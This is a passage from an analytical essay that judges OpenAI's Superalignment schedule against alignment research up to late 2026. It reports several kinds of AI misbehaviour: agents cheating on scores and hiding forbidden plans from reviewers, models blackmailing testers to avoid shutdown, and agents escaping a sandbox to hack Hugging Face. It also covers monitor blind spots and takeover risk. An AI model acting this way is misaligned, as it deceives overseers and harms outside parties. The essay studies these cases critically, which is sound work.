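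There is much better evidence that OpenAI under-resourced the effort. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The CriticGPT researchers also had to leave out their most informative comparison because of its cost, although some of that cost may have been for human labour rather than chips. If OpenAI did under-resource the project, it was never a fair test of what a fifth of a leading company's compute could achieve, and we can learn little from its end about whether four years could have been enough. Still, a shortage of compute can't be the whole explanation, because plenty of research teams carry on for years with less than they were promised.

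Conflict among OpenAI's leaders accounts for the timing. Five of Kahn's sources said that access to compute got worse after the board crisis, and his sources thought that only Sutskever had enough influence to win the argument for more. A sixth said that the problems had been there from the start. The later reporting supports the sixth source, since a commitment that was never realistic would have gone unmet even without a fight over Altman. Both accounts can be true if a bad situation got worse. A power struggle is not evidence of how difficult alignment is, because it could equally have wrecked a team working on an easy problem. But it does expose a weakness in the plan, which made four years of research depend on one man's standing with his colleagues.

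The explanation closest to OpenAI's own is that it changed strategy. If Altman and Brockman had concluded that researchers can't make superintelligence safe in advance and have to learn from each model in turn, that would be a judgment about the problem, close to what LeCun and Cotra said in 2023. But they set out this approach in reply to a public resignation, and they cited no finding that had changed their minds. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, thought the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The evidence doesn't go that far, because Leike complained that safety came second to products, and a company can rank a risk too low without dismissing it.

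The resignations made it easy to close the team, but OpenAI could have appointed a new leader, kept the 25 or so researchers together and kept the date. Its decision not to is the closest thing to a decision to drop the target, and a change in priorities or strategy explains it better than anything the team discovered. The break-up is therefore only weak evidence about how hard alignment is. For example, someone might think alignment is equally likely to be tractable or intractable, and expect a break-up like this 30% of the time if it's tractable and 40% if it's intractable. The news should raise their probability that it's intractable from 50% to 57%.

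## How does the work stand against the original schedule?

Leike drew up his schedule for one team, which OpenAI closed before the first date arrived. But alignment research continued at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, some of it by former members of the team, so it is fairer to ask how far the whole field had got by each date.

| Date | What Leike wanted by then | How the field stood |
|---|---|---|
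| Mid-2025 | Techniques he would trust to align an automated researcher, with little left to do but engineering | Missed. Methods that worked well on current models arrived a few months later, but not for work that people struggle to judge |
| Mid-2026 | The automated researcher mostly done | Partly met. Agents did the engineering and beat people on problems with a clear score, but failed at open-ended research |
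| Mid-2027 | The alignment of superintelligence solved | Not yet due, and very unlikely |

### Techniques to trust by mid-2025

Leike told Filan that the test for 2025 was whether the team had techniques that would make it confident enough to hand a lot of work to the system. In the months before that date, developers were mostly discovering new problems. They had started to train models with much more reinforcement learning, and Leike's *Alignment is not solved* lists some of the results. OpenAI's o1 had high rates of deception in evaluations, and its successor o3 lied a lot. Most of these early models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 set a record for deception, though Anthropic fixed most of this before releasing the model in May 2025. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, which suggests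 that the problem had not been reduced to engineering.

He later admitted that the memo had not aged well. Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment is automated auditing, in which one AI system puts the model in a difficult scenario and tries to make it misbehave, and another judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models from May, and Opus 4.5 in November was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

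These scores would mean little if the models behaved well only because they recognised a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for this inside the models and found a dataset in Opus 4.5's training that was causing a lot of test awareness. When they removed the dataset, the model became less aware of being tested and less misaligned. If test awareness had been producing the good scores, reducing it should have made them worse. Leike concluded that test awareness played a fairly minor part, but said he couldn't speak for other companies' models.

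In 2023 Leike proposed GPT-5's alignment as an early sign of whether the work was on course, and by the end of 2025 that sign was fairly good. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a researcher's March 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, agrees that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but says the improvement was too small for the higher stakes that greater capability brings.

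The 2025 methods still fall short of the milestone because they depend on people reading and understanding what a model produces. Leike expects this to stop working once models do things people can't follow. Improving a model would then feel like raising its score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He wanted techniques for handing over research, including the parts that are hard to judge, but his team had made little progress on them.

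### Agents repeat the team's experiment

In April 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents worked on the Superalignment team's best-known problem, training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Two of the researchers, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had been on that OpenAI team. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel, each in its own isolated workspace. The agents shared findings and code, and could propose ideas, run experiments and submit predictions for scoring any number of times.

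The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, using a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. This is close to reward modelling, on which the OpenAI team had recovered only about 10% of the gap between teacher and ceiling. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. If the teacher scored 60 and the ceiling was 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

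The agents also found ways to cheat. Every submission returned a score, so an agent could find the correct answer to an example by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. Agents did this for the examples they were least sure of. On a maths task they noticed that the most common answer was often right, and on a coding task they ran the programs. None of these shortcuts involved learning from a weak supervisor, and the researchers hadn't predicted any of them. The researchers used the chat task for the main result because it was the hardest to cheat on, but agents could still score unlimited runs and pick the lucky ones, so 97% is probably somewhat too high.

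Wen and colleagues then tried the agents' ideas on other tasks. The best one also worked on maths and coding, while another worked on maths but not coding. They tested a third on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected they had applied it badly, since they had tried only one way of drawing out the model's own judgment. Even so, the agents did much better on the small experiment than on the real problem it was meant to represent.

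### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The strongest evidence for progress came in August, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner picked ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking, and had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents search for training methods to reduce each one. The teams worked on small open models for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could not copy behavior from a stronger model.

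The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, they calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

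Models trained with the agents' top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better on almost every failure in automated multi-turn audits, which nobody had used to choose the methods.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model usage, not counting the training chips, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

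But Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had one attempt each and could not see how their idea performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The study shows that an inexpensive search with constant feedback can outperform an expert's first guess, but an expert with the same feedback might do much better.

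Starting the agents from a human idea did not help. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. Wen and colleagues had found that giving each agent a different broad direction helped a lot, mostly because it stopped them from all trying the same thing. In both studies, though, people had already chosen the problem and built the measure of success.

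Another test looks a lot like the first step of Leike's bootstrapping plan. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, which covered only the ten failures. The early version had also already been trained on some alignment data. Nobody checked whether the gains would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

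The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. The figure covers only the cheating that the monitors noticed. The reviewer that approved the code and the model that confirmed suspected cheating were both Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so they might well share the agents' blind spots.

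### Two rejected papers

In both studies, agents worked on problems with a score they could raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without such a score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, and had an author of each paper review what the agent wrote. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and each reviewer had spent months on the same question.

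One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed too much for a model to be reliable. Opus 4.8 had six days for each, along with $3,000 of model usage and additional computing credit. The reviewers gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The engineering went well. The agents repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents also began with sensible hypotheses, close to the ones the human authors had started with.

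They then gave up on these too soon. The agent on the personas paper planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside its model that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed. Neither spent half of its model budget. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as human reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

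This mildly supports Leike's premise that evaluating research is easier than doing it, because the AI reviewers were better critics than the agents were researchers. But Kirgis and colleagues warn that both papers were bad, so reviewers that reject everything would have looked equally good.

The failures were also relatively safe, since a paper that everyone recognises as bad wastes only a week and some money. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between automated research that visibly fails to find a solution and research with undetected errors, which leaves people wrongly believing they have succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the results didn't support them.

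Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and had their own answers to the same questions. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. Newer models may do better, but the three studies are consistent with each other. In 2023 Leike expected the industry to automate the engineering and wanted his team to automate decisions about what research to do. By mid-2026 agents could do most of the engineering. They could also replace some of the decisions with a broad search when a problem had a score, but they still decided badly when it didn't.

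OpenAI has since set new dates for automating AI research in general, not alignment in particular. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman had set both dates in October 2025. OpenAI's research staff now use 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. eWeek points out that this measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning was still a minimal share of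 what the agents produced. The March 2028 target is almost two years later than Leike's date for an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI says such a system could also do alignment research, but that would depend on whether people could trust its work.

### The July hack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents found and exploited an unknown software flaw to escape their isolated environment, reached the internet and communicated with one another, according to *AI公司内部加速与减速之争* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* quotes one agent's logged reasoning, in which it wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", but that it should continue because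 the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

OpenAI defined alignment as following human intent, and this agent had correctly worked out what people intended before going against it. Leike had predicted in 2023 that language models would know what people want and that the hard part would be getting them to act on it. The agent also treated what the others were doing as a reason to join in. That is worrying for a plan to run thousands of copies of an AI researcher, because a large group is much less safe if one copy's bad behavior encourages the rest.

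OpenAI shut down part of its training system when it discovered the breach, and restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it added restrictions to Astra, its most capable model, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. In September OpenAI wrote that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and that it could not assume alignment would keep pace. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company had acknowledged another case of misalignment the day before it announced the intern.

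David Robinson, the lead writer of Astra's safety report, later resigned, saying AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thought the report should have alarmed anyone who read it. But Robinson's complaint was about safety culture, and a careless company can have accidents even when the problem is manageable with enough care.

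That is one reason the hack doesn't settle whether alignment could be solved by 2027. The agents were taking a test of hacking in an environment that OpenAI later had to strengthen, so poor security explains part of what happened. People could also read the agents' reasoning afterwards and see where it went wrong, which developers need to do to improve their methods. The failure shows that OpenAI had not reliably aligned its agents in July 2026, but it doesn't show how much work remains. A year without incidents wouldn't have shown that either, since the target was about much more capable systems.

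The commentary in Social Europe blames companies for training models to maximise crude scores, and finds no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape control. Paul Christiano, who co-invented RLHF and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, also blames training that rewards high scores, but is far less confident that anyone can fix it. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the lectures he gave late in the year, speaking only for himself. He says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. That would make progress hard to measure, because a model that has stopped cheating could earn the same score as one that hides it better.

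Christiano also thinks the hack followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

### "Increasingly looks solvable"

Leike had made his most hopeful case in January, six months before the hack, in *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". He wrote that he had never been so optimistic about alignment. Simple changes to training had corrected serious misbehavior, and models were getting close to the ability needed for an automated alignment researcher, which he called "in sight". He also wrote that aligning superintelligence was still unsolved and might be extremely difficult.

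His hope rested on how much research Claude already did. At Anthropic it wrote almost all of the research code, ran standard experiments and read most of the transcripts. Since early 2025 it had been able to pass the alignment team's interview on brainstorming research ideas. In an informal poll, the team's managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If losing that many people would have cut output as much as losing the tools, the tools made each remaining person about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. That gain was far below the hundredfold one Leike had hoped for in 2023, though the models have improved since the poll.

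Leike didn't think agents' poor research judgment would stop the plan. His team spent only a small fraction of its time on decisions that required good judgment, and he thought agents could make up for bad judgment by trying many things, keeping the most interesting results and repeating them. If such decisions take 5% of the time and agents do everything else instantly, research could be up to 20 times faster. Chen and colleagues' results support him on problems where results can be scored. But in the two rejected papers, a few bad early decisions wasted most of the work that followed, which suggests that time is a poor measure of how much judgment matters.

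A reader replied under the essay that repeating results doesn't help against errors the models share. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, but a field staffed by copies of one model would lose much of that protection. The reader also argued that people can't check the models' judgments separately, because they run through all of the work. For example, an agent writing a program decides how to structure it, what to plot and which patterns are worth reporting. The objection is plausible enough to take seriously, because although repetition would expose a lucky result, a model that chose the wrong thing to measure would probably make the same choice each time.

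Others accept that the problem may be solvable but question whether anyone will solve it in time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Leike also distinguishes a solvable problem from a solved one. Calling alignment solvable means that enough work could solve it, but doesn't give us a date.

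In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing of alignment, put at more than 10% the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years. According to Ali (2026), he also said Anthropic still had no plan to solve the problem. Huxiu reports him as saying that Anthropic had no solution for aligning superintelligence. The difference matters because Leike had described a plan in January but agreed there was no solution.

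Christiano's change of view probably matters most for the schedule. In 2023 he expected AI systems to do a lot of useful research while the risk of a takeover was still small. By late 2026 he saw a risk that large numbers of AI models would try, perhaps successfully, to bring down a government in 2027. He put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. If he is right, the safe period for using AI to do alignment research may be ending soon after agents became useful for the parts of that research that are easy to measure.

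### The months left before mid-2027

In October 2026, about nine months remained. To meet the target, someone would have to build an AI system that is good at open-ended alignment research and find convincing evidence that people can trust it. That system would then have to work out how to align superintelligence, and other researchers would have to accept the result. Leike had allowed a year just for the work on superintelligence.

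Faster agents would not remove all of the delay. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour, but they expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days. In nine months, a team could run about 13,000 half-hour experiments one after another, but only 39 that last a week. It could run many at once, unless each one depends on the result of the last. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

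OpenAI's own dates don't fit the old deadline either. If its automated AI researcher arrives in March 2028 and the final step still takes a year, superintelligence alignment would be solved in about March 2029, nearly two years late. That date also assumes people could trust the system as soon as it arrived. OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance to an announcement of success by the deadline, and that still looks about right.

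Leike had thought a delay would matter less if weak models caused it, because superintelligence would then be further away too. This partly applies, since the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed through poor judgment, not bad intentions. But that same summer, other agents broke out of a test and hacked a company. Models can evidently become dangerous in some ways before they are good at open-ended research, so a delay caused by weak research ability is less reassuring than Leike hoped.

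More people in the industry now want to slow down to gain time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped companies would slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. Christiano thinks we should probably slow down now. But slowing work on one model doesn't necessarily slow a company. In the week after OpenAI put extra restrictions on Astra, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models so quickly that the shift offset about 85% of the drop.
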